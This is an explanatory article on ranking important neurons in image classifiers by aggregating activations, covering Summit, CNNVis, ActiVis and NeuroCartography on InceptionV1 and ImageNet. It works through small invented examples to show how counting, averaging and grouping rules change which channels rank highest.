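# Finding Important Neurons in Image Classifiers by Aggregating Activations over a Dataset

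## What an important neuron could mean

Activation aggregation is a way to find which internal parts of an image classifier are associated with which kinds of picture. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "tench" or "strawberry", from a fixed list. The network has thousands of small components between the pixels and the label, called units or neurons, and each gives a stronger or weaker response (an activation) to each photograph. Activation aggregation collects these responses over many photographs of one class, combines them into one score per unit, and ranks the units by score. A researcher can then study only the top ten or twenty units for "tench".

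Calling the top-ranked units important can mean at least three things, and a unit can be important in one sense but not in another. Understanding how requires some knowledge of what a unit is.

### From photograph to class score

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. Their basic part is the filter, a small grid of learned weights. The network slides the filter across the image and, at each position, computes a weighted sum of the values underneath. A rectifier then replaces every negative sum with zero. The resulting grid, called the activation map, has large values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. For example, a filter for vertical edges gives high values along a door frame and values near zero on a blank wall.

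Each layer has many filters, so it produces a stack of maps. The next layer's filters run over the whole stack, so they can respond to combinations of things that earlier filters detected separately. A filter together with its map is called a channel. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture a layer's output as a cube, with two dimensions for position in the image and the third for the channels.

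Strictly speaking, every cell of that cube is a separate neuron, but all the cells in one channel share the same weights and differ only in which patch of the photograph feeds them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls them replicated units. An ear detector for the top left corner and one for the bottom right are the same detector in two places, so it makes sense to count the whole channel as one neuron. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), which describes the aggregation system covered in the next section, also counts each channel as one neuron. However, reducing a channel's map to one number discards the location. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of a channel for floppy ears that helps to classify a photograph as a Labrador retriever, which is more informative when one also knows where in the photograph the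 channel was active.

The last layers turn channels into an answer. In the network that most of this work uses, the final convolutional stage has 1,024 channels. The network averages each map to a single number $a_j$ and then computes, for every class $c$, a weighted sum:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj}\, a_j$$

Here $w_{cj}$ is the learned weight connecting channel $j$ to class $c$, $b_c$ is a constant, and $S_c$ is the class score, or logit. A final softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one: $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$.

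Researchers who want to find evidence for a class usually use the class's score rather than its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the probability of "tench" can rise merely because the scores of other classes have fallen.

### ImageNet and InceptionV1

The usual test bed is the part of ImageNet used in an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images per class, and another 50 per class for validation, which measures accuracy on images outside the training set. Many of the classes are narrow, and 120 of them are dog breeds. The organisers took the photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers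 to vote on whether each one showed the object. The organisers then checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

The labels are clean, but each image has only one. A photograph of a tench is labeled "tench" whatever else is in it, and the label doesn't separate the fish from the hands holding it. A network can lower its training error by using anything that reliably appears with the label.

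The network is InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They entered it in the 2014 competition as GoogLeNet and won. Its main body is a chain of nine modules. Each module runs filters of three sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) in parallel, alongside a fourth branch that first takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The module then stacks the maps from all four branches. In the first module, the branches supply 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, for a total of 256. Interpretability researchers call the modules' outputs mixed3a, mixed3b and so on up to mixed5b, and treat them as the network's layers.

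From the first module to the last, the maps shrink from 28×28 positions to 7×7 while the channels increase from 256 to 1,024. The sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list add up to 5,488 channels and about 1.2 million separate cells across the nine modules. Having far fewer channels than cells to examine is a second, practical reason for treating the channel as the unit. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression in what the channels respond to, from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects.

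A single InceptionV1, given one crop of each image, has a top-5 error of 10.07%, so its five best guesses miss the right label about one time in ten. (The winning competition entry reached 6.67% by using seven networks and 144 crops per image.) The network is old now, but it appeals to researchers doing this kind of work partly because its units are easy to interpret. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used it because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", though the researchers did not yet know why. A method that gives clear results on InceptionV1 may give messier ones on other networks.

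A unit can also be a hidden unit in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. These units respond once per patch, and one can summarise and rank them in the same way as channels.

### One image at a time, one unit at a time

Well before anyone aggregated activations over a million images, researchers explained single predictions with heatmaps over the photograph. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues is an early, simple example. It computes the derivative of one class's score with respect to every pixel in one image, which takes a single backward pass through the network. The size of the derivative shows how much the score would move if that pixel changed slightly. A colour pixel has three values, so the method keeps the largest of the three derivatives. Bright regions in the map tend to lie on the object.

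A heatmap like this applies to only one photograph, and it doesn't separate the contributions of individual units. If a dog's head lights up, the map doesn't show whether the score depended on a channel for ears, snouts or fur, because it combines everything that passed through those pixels. Hohman and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to know what the network relies on for a whole class has to inspect many explanations and find the common elements by eye, which gets tiresome after a handful. A class has up to 1,300 training images. Averaging the heatmaps doesn't help much either, because the tench is on the left in one photograph and across the middle in the next.

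Researchers also tried to explain single units. The method that takes the least computation is to run the dataset through the network and look at the images that activate the unit most. Feature visualisation instead creates a synthetic image of what activates the unit. The researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Without further constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reviews remedies, such as shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each adjustment, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes remain.

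Real images that activate a unit also contain whatever usually accompanies the thing it responds to, and the viewer cannot easily tell the two apart. A synthetic image avoids most of that problem, but it normally shows one extreme example and can hide the range of things the unit responds to. For example, the synthetic image for one channel in mixed4a looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. When the researchers generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. The real photographs that activated the channel included one of a spoon with roughly the right colour and texture. Another channel, in mixed4e, responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Such units, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic, and no single caption fits them.

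Even a perfect caption for a channel would not show how the channel relates to a class. Knowing that a channel responds to fur, for example, is not enough to determine how often it is active on photographs of white wolves, or whether the score for "white wolf" depends on it. Simonyan and colleagues applied the synthetic method to whole classes by adjusting an image to raise a class score, and got pictures in which several aspects of the class appear at once. These pictures show what the network associates with the class, but not which units are responsible.

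Aggregation can combine the two views because a channel has the same weights for every image, wherever the object is, so its responses can be collected in one column and counted or averaged. That only makes sense if the channel also means roughly the same thing each time. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* lists this assumption among its open concerns, and polysemantic units clearly cast doubt on it.

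### Active, selective, needed

Suppose we have the activations of every unit on every training image. Hohman and colleagues write that importance "can be defined in multiple ways", and for a given class it helps to distinguish three definitions.

A unit may be strongly active for the class, meaning that its average response to tench photographs is high or that it is often among the most active units in its layer. It may be selective for the class, meaning that it is more active on tench than on photographs of other things. Researchers commonly express selectivity as an index between 0 and 1. Or the unit may be necessary for the prediction, so that the network gets tench photographs wrong without it. The direct way to test this is ablation, which involves fixing the unit's output, usually at zero, and measuring how far accuracy on the class falls. Overall accuracy is too insensitive for this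 test, because with 1,000 classes of equal size, a network that went from recognising every tench to recognising none would lose only a tenth of a percentage point.

A small invented classifier shows how much the three meanings can differ. Its two classes are zebra and horse, and the three units before its last layer respond to grass, stripes and a stiff upright mane. Within each class, every photograph produces the same three activations. The score for "horse" is always 8, and the score for "zebra" is the weighted sum of the three activations.

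| Unit | Activation on zebras | Activation on horses | Weight in the zebra score | Zebra score on a zebra photograph with the unit at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 9 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Stripes | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Mane | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With all its units in place, the classifier gives a zebra photograph a zebra score of 15 (3 from stripes, 12 from the mane) and a horse photograph a zebra score of 6. It classifies both correctly, since 15 is above 8 and 6 is below it.

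The grass unit is the most active of the three on zebras, but horses stand on grass too, and the last layer ignores this unit. The stripes unit is by far the most selective, with 6 against 0. Yet the classifier still recognises every zebra when the stripes unit is set to zero, because the zebra score of 12 is still higher than the horse score of 8. The mane unit is the least active of the three on zebras, but it is the only one that the prediction depends on. Setting it to zero lowers the zebra score to 3, and the classifier then labels every zebra a horse.

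Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers are right. Many different sets of weights do that, including some that rely very little on stripes.

If two identical copies, each with a weight of 1.5, replace the mane unit, all the scores stay the same. Setting either copy to zero still leaves the zebra score at 9, which is enough to win, but setting both to zero changes the prediction. Whether the prediction needs a unit therefore depends on what the rest of the network computes without it, so it can't be determined from the unit's own activations alone, even averaged over many images.

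In the example, multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 0, 3 and 12 to the zebra score, which ranks the mane first without any ablation. In InceptionV1, that product is exact only for the channels of mixed5b, because their averages feed directly into the class scores. The activations of earlier layers pass through further filters and rectifiers first. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore uses an approximation, multiplying a unit's activation by the rate at which the output rises with it, and acknowledges that many techniques of this kind may be unreliable.

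Activation aggregation does not use those weights. It only requires running the images forward through the network. Activity is then measured by counting or averaging, and selectivity by comparing one class with the others. Whether the prediction needs a unit has to be inferred from those figures or tested separately. The central question about any such ranking is how often a unit that is strongly active for a class is also one that the prediction needs. Only measurements on real networks can answer this, since the zebra classifier shows that either property can occur entirely without the other.

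## Counting the most active channels in every class

In 2019, Hohman and colleagues at Georgia Tech released Summit, an interactive system that summarises what InceptionV1 detects in each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, Summit counts how often each channel is among the most active in its layer. It then estimates which channels feed into which in the next layer, and draws the top-scoring channels and their links as a graph. To see how the network represents white wolves, a user can pick that class from a list and look at a small selection of channels instead of all 5,488.

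### From activation maps to counts

The program first runs every training image through the network once. In each layer, it reduces every activation map to its largest value. Hohman and colleagues preferred the maximum to the mean because a mean can dampen a relevant channel's response. The results for layer $l$ form a matrix $Z^l$ with one row per image and one column per channel, where $Z^l_{ij}$ is the highest activation of channel $j$ anywhere in image $i$. For mixed5b, the matrix has about 1.28 million rows and 1,024 columns.

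To summarise one class, the program keeps only the rows of images with that label. In each row, it marks the most active channels with a 1 and gives all the others a 0. It then adds up the marks in each column:

$$A^l_{cj} = \sum_{i \in c} M^l_{ij}$$

Here $M^l_{ij}$ is the mark for channel $j$ on image $i$, and the sum runs over all images of class $c$. If a class has 1,300 images and a channel's count is 900, the channel was among the most active in its layer on 900 of those images. Repeating this for every class gives a table of counts for each layer, with one row for each of the 1,000 classes and one column for each channel.

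The program selects images by their label, so the counts for "tench" include tench photographs that the network misclassifies. The counts also depend on how many images a class has. A count of 700 means a channel was nearly always among the most active in a class of 732 images, but only about half the time in a class of 1,300. To list the classes most similar to a chosen one, Summit uses the cosine similarity between their rows in the table, which depends on the proportions between the counts and not on their overall size.

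### A fixed number or a share of the total

The counts depend on how many channels the program marks in each image. Hohman and colleagues describe two rules for this.

The simpler rule marks a fixed number $k$ of channels. This works badly when one channel is far more active than the rest, because the next $k-1$ channels get the same mark as the dominant one. It also works badly when many channels are about equally active. If $k$ is 5 and twenty channels have almost the same maximum, the rule marks only five of them.

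The alternative is to mark channels up to a fixed share of the row's total. The program divides each value in the row by the row's sum, then marks channels from the most active down until their shares add up to a threshold. An image with one dominant channel therefore gets fewer marks than an image with many similarly active channels.

Hohman and colleagues used the share rule for activations, with a threshold of 3%. They chose it because the channel maxima often followed a power law, with a few very high values and mostly low ones. Taking a fixed number of channels doesn't suit such a distribution well, since the first channel's value can be much higher than the fifth's.

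An invented example with three images and five channels shows how the rules differ. Each image's maxima add up to 20. With only five channels, a 3% threshold would be too low to be useful, so the example uses 65%, or 13 out of 20.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Channel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum on image A | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum on image B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
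| Maximum on image C | 1 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Count, top two channels | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Count, 65% share, stopping before the threshold | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Count, 65% share, stopping after the threshold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of the maxima | 6.3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

If the program marks the top two channels, it marks channels 1 and 2 on images A and B, and channels 3 and 4 on image C. Channels 1 and 2 tie for the most marks, even though channel 1 is three times as active as channel 2 on image A.

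The share rule has two versions, because Hohman and colleagues define the stopping point inconsistently. In their formula, the marked channels' shares cannot add up to more than the threshold. On image A, channel 1 has 12, and adding channel 2 would bring the total to 16, which is above 13, so the program marks only channel 1. On image B, it marks channels 1 and 2, which add up to 11. On image C, it marks only channel 3.

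In the written description, however, the program marks channels until their total exceeds the threshold, including the channel that pushes it over. This adds a mark for channel 2 on image A, channel 3 on image B and channel 4 on image C. Channels 1, 2 and 3 then have two marks each, so the same data and threshold produce a three-way tie instead of the clear winner from the other version.

In a real layer, the effect of adding one more channel per image depends on how unequal the activations are. If all 1,024 channels of mixed5b had the same maximum, each would hold about 0.1% of the total, so a 3% threshold would cover 30 channels and one more would make little difference. If the maxima fell off in proportion to one over the square root of the channel's rank, the top channel would hold 1.6%, and the formula would mark two channels while the written description would mark three. If they fell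 off in proportion to one over the rank, the top channel alone would hold 13%, so the formula would mark no channels and the written description would mark one.

The formula therefore fails on images with one dominant channel, one of the cases the share rule was meant to handle, so the written description is more likely to match what the program does. The public code, *summit notebooks*, has a separate notebook for generating the activation matrices, where anyone reusing the method can check the stopping point.

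### Counting compared with averaging

The channels rank differently again in the last row of the table. Channel 3 has a higher mean than channel 2 because it reaches 9 on image C, while channel 2 never gets above 5. Yet channel 2 is among the top two channels on two images, and channel 3 on only one. A count depends only on how often a channel is near the top of its layer, whereas a mean depends on the size of each response, so a very strong response to a single image can raise a channel's rank.

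Earlier systems used averages. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described CNNVis, a tool for experts who design and debug networks. It computes each neuron's mean activation on every class:

$$\bar{a}_n(c) = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i \in c} a_n(i)$$

where $a_n(i)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on image $i$ and $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$. Their case studies used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 very small images in ten classes, so each neuron had a list of ten averages. Averaging over classes also kept the computation manageable, since comparing neurons on every training image would have taken too long.

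CNNVis then clusters neurons with similar lists and displays a few representatives from each cluster. Liu and colleagues assumed that neurons with similar activations have similar roles. They mainly wanted to make a large layer readable, but the display can also serve as a rough ranking. It shows each neuron as an image patch that activates it strongly, and the user can size the patch by the neuron's average activation on chosen classes, its maximum activation, or its contribution to the final result. CNNVis offered activity and contribution as separate options three years before Summit.

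*ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) puts the averages into a table that users can sort. Each column is a neuron, and each row is either one example or a subset of examples. Darker cells mean stronger activations. By default, each class has one subset, but users can define others. In a question classifier, for instance, a user might add a row for all questions that begin with "What is" and compare it with the class rows. Sorting the columns by one class's row ranks the neurons by their mean activation on that class.

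Kahng and a colleague at Georgia Tech built ActiVis with Facebook, which deployed it on its internal machine learning platform. Training sets there often had billions of rows, so the program had to compute the averages quickly. It makes a matrix $S$ that records which examples belong to which subsets, and a matrix $V$ of activations with one row per example and one column per neuron. The product $S^{\top}V$ contains the sum of each neuron's activations over each subset, and dividing by the subset sizes gives the means. The computation time grows in proportion to the number of examples, and Kahng and colleagues found that it was about the same as the time needed to test the model.

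Summit's table of counts can be computed in the same way as the table of means, by replacing the activations in $V$ with 0s and 1s and leaving out the final division. The systems therefore differ mainly in what they do to each image's activations before adding them up.

An average doesn't show how much a neuron's activation varies within a subset. One researcher at Facebook asked for more detail, and the ActiVis team first tried adding each neuron's variance and distribution. Other researchers there warned that such summaries could mislead, since they might miss patterns that involve many neurons. The team instead added a two-dimensional plot of individual examples that places those with similar activations close together.

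### Linking channels between layers

A table of counts treats each layer separately. It may show that a channel for dogs' heads is often active on white wolves, but not which earlier channels made it active. Hohman and colleagues therefore added a second kind of aggregation, which estimates how strongly each channel influences the channels in the next layer.

In a fully connected layer, each unit is a weighted sum of the units before it, so an earlier unit's influence is just its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. A convolutional layer requires an extra step. Each filter consists of slices, with one slice for every channel in the layer before. The network convolves each earlier channel's map with its slice and adds up the results:

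$$Y_j = \sum_i X_i * K^{(j)}_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the map of earlier channel $i$, $K^{(j)}_i$ is the matching slice of the filter for later channel $j$, and $*$ stands for convolution. Each term in the sum is a map of what channel $i$ alone adds to channel $j$ at every position. Summit reduces this map to one number by taking its largest value:

$$L_{ij} = \max\left(X_i * K^{(j)}_i\right)$$

Hohman and colleagues considered summing the values in the map or taking its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values). They chose the maximum value instead because they thought classification depends more on how strongly a feature, such as a dog's ear, appears than on how many places it appears in.

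For every image and every later channel, the program marks the five earlier channels with the largest influence. Adding up these marks over a class gives $I^l_{cij}$, the number of images in the class on which channel $i$ was one of the five main inputs to channel $j$. Hohman and colleagues fixed the number at five here because the influence values followed a power law less often than the activations did.

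InceptionV1's modules contain branches, so some routes between neighbouring mixed layers pass through an additional inner layer. Such a route has two links, each with its own count, and the program uses the smaller count for the whole route.

Taking the maximum has a drawback that Hohman and colleagues do not discuss. Filters can have negative weights, so an earlier channel can suppress a later one as well as activate it. An invented example with three earlier channels and a map of four positions shows what happens to a suppressing link.

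| Earlier channel | What it adds at the four positions | Maximum | Sum | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 |
| Ears | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Water | −6, −7, −5, 0 | 0 | −18 | 10.5 |

Together, the three channels add 3, −2, −2 and 3 at the four positions, so the later channel's map after the rectifier is 3, 0, 0, 3. Removing the water channel would change the map to 9, 5, 3, 3, raising its maximum from 3 to 9. Removing either of the other channels would have a smaller effect. But the largest value in the water channel's row is 0, so it ranks last by maximum.

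In a real layer with hundreds of earlier channels, an input that only suppresses will almost never be among the top five. Summit's links therefore show what activated a channel but not what suppressed it. This matters for telling similar classes apart, because a network might use a feature to rule out one of them. The Frobenius norm would rank the water channel first, but it discards the sign, so a user couldn't tell suppression from activation.

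CNNVis groups the connections between clusters of neurons and preserves their sign. Averaging all the weights between two clusters could cancel strong positive weights against strong negative ones, so Liu and colleagues average the positive and negative weights separately and draw them in green and red. However, these averages use only the trained weights, not the neurons' activations, so a strong connection looks the same whether or not the images of a class ever activate the neurons it connects.

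### From counts to a graph of each class

The activation counts and influence counts form a graph of the network, with channels as vertices and influences as links. For one class, this graph typically has a few thousand vertices and a few hundred thousand links. Hohman and colleagues reduced it to a readable size with Personalized PageRank, a version of the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages.

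PageRank is easiest to picture as a random walk. At each step, a walker either follows a link from the current vertex, choosing strong links more often, or jumps to another vertex in the graph. A vertex's score is the fraction of time that the walker spends there. In the personalised version, the jumps favour certain vertices. The scores satisfy

$$r_v = (1-d)\,p_v + d\sum_u r_u\,\frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_x w_{ux}}$$

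where $r_v$ is the score of vertex $v$, $p_v$ is the probability that a jump lands on it, $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the link from $u$ to $v$, and $d$ is the probability of following a link, commonly 0.85. In Summit, the activation counts determine where the jumps land, and the influence counts are the link weights. The program starts from rough scores and applies the formula for 100 iterations, using the scores from each round to compute the next.

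A channel can therefore get a high score from a high activation count or from strong links from channels with high scores. Before running the algorithm, the program divides each activation count by the largest count in its layer. Hohman and colleagues did this because layers have different numbers of possible links. The first and last layers, mixed3a and mixed5b, have only one neighbouring layer each, which would otherwise lower their scores.

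The program then uses the share rule again to select channels within each layer, adding the highest-scoring ones until they hold 7.5% of the layer's total PageRank score. Hohman and colleagues call the selected channels and their links an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 work on language models, uses the term differently, for a graph of the computational steps behind a model's output on a single prompt, traced through a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model.

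Summit displays the graph in rows, with mixed3a at the bottom and mixed5b at the top. Each channel appears as its feature visualisation, sized by its activation count, and the thickness of a link shows the influence count. Hovering over a channel shows the ten patches from real photographs that activate it most, which helps when the synthetic image is hard to interpret. A slider hides channels with low counts.

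The number and size of the channels in a row give a rough idea of how the network represents the class at that layer. In mixed5a, the graph for "strawberry" has only a few large channels, which Hohman and colleagues interpret as specific strawberry detectors. The graph for "drum" has many smaller channels in the same layer, which they take to mean that the network needs to combine several detectors to represent a drum.

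A channel's size in the display reflects its activation count, which can differ from its PageRank score. A channel with a modest count may enter the graph because of its links but appear small. Anyone using Summit to list important channels has to choose whether to rank them by activation count or by PageRank.

Despite its name, an attribution graph does not use the class score. It ends at mixed5b, and the counts, links and PageRank calculation do not use the weights $w_{cj}$ that turn the mixed5b channels into class scores. Two mixed5b channels with the same activation counts and links for "tench" would therefore look equally important in the graph, even if one had a large positive weight that raised the "tench" score and the other had a large negative weight that lowered it.

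Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on the best way to compute attribution. They suggest that the procedure could start from relevance scores instead of activations. These scores estimate how much each unit contributed to the output. The marking, counting and graph algorithm would stay the same.

### Cost and settings

Hohman and colleagues processed all 1,000 classes in under 24 hours on an NVIDIA DGX-1, a workstation with eight GPUs. Visualising a single class on one GPU takes a few minutes. Before generating the final graphs, they excluded five channels in the first two layers that were highly active whatever the image showed.

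Measuring influences takes more computation than counting activations, because a normal convolution adds up the maps from the earlier channels without keeping them, and Summit needs the maximum of each one. For example, a layer with 100 input channels and 128 filters normally produces 128 output maps per image, but Summit has to compute 12,800 separate maps to measure the influences. PageRank adds about 30 seconds per class, or a little over eight hours for all 1,000 classes if run one after another.

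Hohman and colleagues chose the three settings (3% for activations, five inputs for influences and 7.5% for the graph) by looking at histograms. They report that the choice made little difference in their tests as the number of images grew, but give no figures. More images can make each count less noisy, but they can't remove the effect of the marking rule. In the example with five channels, repeating the same three images a thousand times would multiply every count by a thousand and leave the disagreement between the rules unchanged.

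### Grouping channels that detect the same thing

Summit scores channels individually, although several may respond to the same feature. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of channels 460 and 483 in mixed4c, which both respond to dogs' faces. Someone looking at one channel at a time can easily miss this overlap. The NeuroCartography system, whose team included three of Summit's four creators, groups channels that detect the same concept and then scores the groups.

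The program first looks for channels that respond to the same photographs. For each channel $i$, it finds $X_i$, the set of 200 training images with the highest activation maxima. The similarity of two channels is the number of images that their sets share, divided by the number of different images in the two sets together:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{|X_i \cap X_j|}{|X_i \cup X_j|}$$

This is the Jaccard similarity, which is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Calculating it for every pair would be slow, since mixed5b alone has more than half a million pairs, so the program uses locality-sensitive hashing, which puts similar items into the same bucket with high probability without comparing them directly. With the settings that Park and colleagues chose, two channels with similarity $s$ end up together with probability $1-(1-s^3)^{2000}$. This is more than 99% for channels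 that share 50 of their 200 images, a similarity of 1/7, and about 3% for channels that share only 10.

Channels can share many top images even if they detect different things, such as cars and roads, which often appear together. The program therefore also checks whether the channels are active in the same places. It samples up to 100 images for each preliminary group, records the positions where each channel's activation is above zero, and again uses hashing to find channels whose positions overlap heavily. Two channels stay in the same group if they match on at least one sampled image.

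To decide which groups matter for a class, Park and colleagues count channels as Summit did, but mark a fixed number for every image, the five most active in each layer. They cite Summit for that number, although Summit used five for influences and the 3% share for activations. A group's score is the average count of its members, or of the ten with the highest counts if it has more than ten. The link between two groups is the average influence between their members.

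Averaging within a group can hide a very active channel. If one channel in a group has a count of 900 and four others have a count of 100 each, the group scores 260, less than a single channel with a count of 300. Grouping can also help users notice redundancy. A user who sees two channels that detect the same thing grouped together has reason to suspect that the network could work without one of them, but the group's score still measures only how active its members are.

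NeuroCartography also lets a user activate a group without an input image. It sets every value in the members' activation maps to 1, passes the result forward through the network, and shows which later channels respond. This traces the group's effect through several layers, whereas each of Summit's influence counts covers only two adjacent layers.

Polysemantic channels are still hard to group this way, because a channel that responds to both cats and cars doesn't belong entirely with either. *NeurFlow* (2025) addresses this by dividing the features each neuron responds to into semantic groups before clustering the neurons. It then builds a tree for each class, where each node is a neuron group's concept and each link shows how much a lower group contributes to the one above it.

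## What a summary of activations keeps and loses

A channel in mixed5a has 49 values for each photograph, so Summit's count for one channel and the class tench summarizes 63,700 values from 1,300 photographs. To compute such a score, a program has to reduce each photograph's 49 values to one number, combine the numbers from different photographs, and decide which photographs belong to the class. Each choice affects which channels rank highest and discards information that may matter for the prediction.

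### From a map to one number

Summit takes the largest value in each map, which preserves strong responses to small things. Suppose a channel has a value of 10 at one of its 49 positions and 0 everywhere else. Its maximum is 10, but its mean is only about 0.2, the same as for a channel with a value of 0.2 at every position. However, the maximum is also 10 for a channel with a value of 10 at every position, so it can't distinguish a small patch of fur from a photograph full of fur. The mean and standard deviation together distinguish all three cases, but they give two numbers per channel, and ranking channels requires a single number for each.

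Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, compared these options in a program that clusters images by a summary of how a layer responds to them and shows the clusters to a user. In an early layer of Inception-v3, a successor to InceptionV1, the maximum put images with artificial white backgrounds in the same cluster as images that merely contained white areas. Using the minimum as well did not fix this. In many layers a rectifier removes negative values, so the minimum is usually zero and adds little. The mean separated the two kinds of image but split the white-background images into three clusters. The mean with the standard deviation put most of the white-background images in one cluster.

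Bäuerle and colleagues judged the clusters by eye. They found that the mean, with or without the standard deviation, produced the most clusters, but more clusters aren't necessarily better. Their example does show that the maximum loses the extent of a feature, which can distinguish one kind of image from another.

The argument for the mean is more direct in mixed5b, because InceptionV1's last layer computes the class scores from each channel's mean. A channel with a high maximum in one small spot adds little to any class score unless its weight for that class is large.

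Channels also differ in scale. One might range from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10. The next layer's weights can compensate for the difference, so a value of 1 in the first channel may matter as much as 10 in the second. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore divide each unit's activations by its largest absolute value on any image, though one extreme image can then set the scale for all the others. Summit compares the raw maxima within a layer, which favours channels with a large range.

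### From many photographs to one score

The table shows four invented channels, with each channel's response to a photograph already reduced to one number. It adds quantiles to counts and means as ways to combine these numbers across photographs. A quantile is the value that a given share of the photographs fall below. The median is the 50% quantile, and the 90th percentile is the value the channel exceeds on its most active tenth of photographs.

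| Channel | Response to tench photographs | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | Photographs where it is in the top two | Mean on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image frame | 9 on all | 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 9 |
| Water | 6 on all | 6 | 6 | 6 | 80% | 2 |
| Scales | 5 on all | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Landing net | 10 on one in five, 0 on the rest | 2 | 0 | 10 | 20% | 0.1 |

The landing-net channel comes last by mean and by median, but first by the 90th percentile. A high quantile can therefore identify a channel that responds strongly to a minority of the class. It also favours channels that respond to occasional unusual images, and the choice of quantile determines how small a minority can be and still be detected. If only one photograph in twenty showed a net, the 90th percentile would be zero too.

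The count leaves out the scales channel, even though that channel responds to every tench, because two other channels always respond more strongly. Averaging would rank it third.

Quantiles take more storage than counts or means. A program can update a count or a mean after each image and then discard the activations. To compute an exact quantile, it has to keep every value, though it can approximate one from a histogram.

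### True labels or predicted labels

Summit groups photographs by their true label, which suits studying what the network detects in pictures of tench. To study what makes the network predict "tench", one might group by the predicted label instead. This grouping leaves out pictures of tench that the network misclassifies and includes pictures of other things that it labels as tench.

The images labeled as a class can differ a lot from the images a network assigns to that class. Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, examined CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Of the 2,978 X-rays in their example, 1,035 were labeled as pneumonia, and the network predicted pneumonia for the same number. Only 60.6% of those predictions were correct, so the two groups share about 627 X-rays, and each contains about 408 that the other lacks.

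Grouping X-rays by predicted label let Vu and colleagues find a type of error. They used the activations of selected neurons to cluster the X-rays that the network had labelled as pneumonia. In one cluster of 180, 91.3% of the predictions were correct, but in another of 150, only 36.7% were. Heatmaps suggested that for the false positives, the network relied on the edge of the image and not on the lungs. A summary of only the X-rays whose true label was pneumonia would have left out these false positives.

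Restricting the group to correct predictions makes it easier to see how the network classifies a class correctly, but it hides both the images of that class that the network misclassified and the other images it wrongly assigned to the class. Summit groups images by their true labels, so its counts include misclassified images. It partly makes up for this by showing the network's accuracy on each class, along with a histogram of the probabilities it assigned to that class's images. A low accuracy means that the network misclassified many of the images behind the counts.

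### Channels that are active on almost everything

Suppose a channel is among the most active in its layer on 90% of tench photographs. If the figure for all photographs is 5%, the channel has something to do with tench. If it is 88%, the channel is among the most active on most photographs, whatever they show. Looking at one class at a time can't reveal this base-rate problem.

The five channels that Hohman and colleagues excluded from Summit, two in mixed3a and three in mixed3b, are extreme cases. One, channel 67 in mixed3a, responds to the frame of the image. Hohman and colleagues noticed the problem while using the system, confirmed it by hand on more than 100 classes, and then checked all 1,000 with a program.

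The frame channel probably exists because convolutional networks usually pad the border of an image with zeros, which creates an edge around every photograph. Such a channel looks more important when it is summarized by its maximum than by its mean. The maps in mixed3a have 28×28 positions, of which 108 are on the border, so a channel with a value of 9 along the border and 0 inside has a maximum of 9 but a mean of 1.2.

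Always-active channels also take marks away from other channels. In the table, removing the frame channel frees a place in the top two, which raises the scales channel's count from 0% to 80%. The same can happen with Summit's 3% share rule. Suppose two of the 256 channels in mixed3a always have a maximum of 3 and the rest have a maximum of 1. The two strong channels use up 2.3% of the total, which leaves room for only one or two more. Without them, the rule would mark seven or eight. Hohman and colleagues reran the whole aggregation without the five channels, which frees their marks for other channels in a way that hiding them in the display would not.

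Removing channels by hand deals with only the most obvious cases. A channel that is among the most active on half of all photographs would remain and could still have a high count for hundreds of classes. Summit's table of counts allows a more general correction without running the network again. Dividing each count by the number of images in the class gives a rate, and subtracting the channel's average rate over all classes shows whether the class differs from the norm. Dividing each channel by its largest activation, as Bäuerle and colleagues do, would not help, because the frame channel would then have the highest possible value on every photograph.

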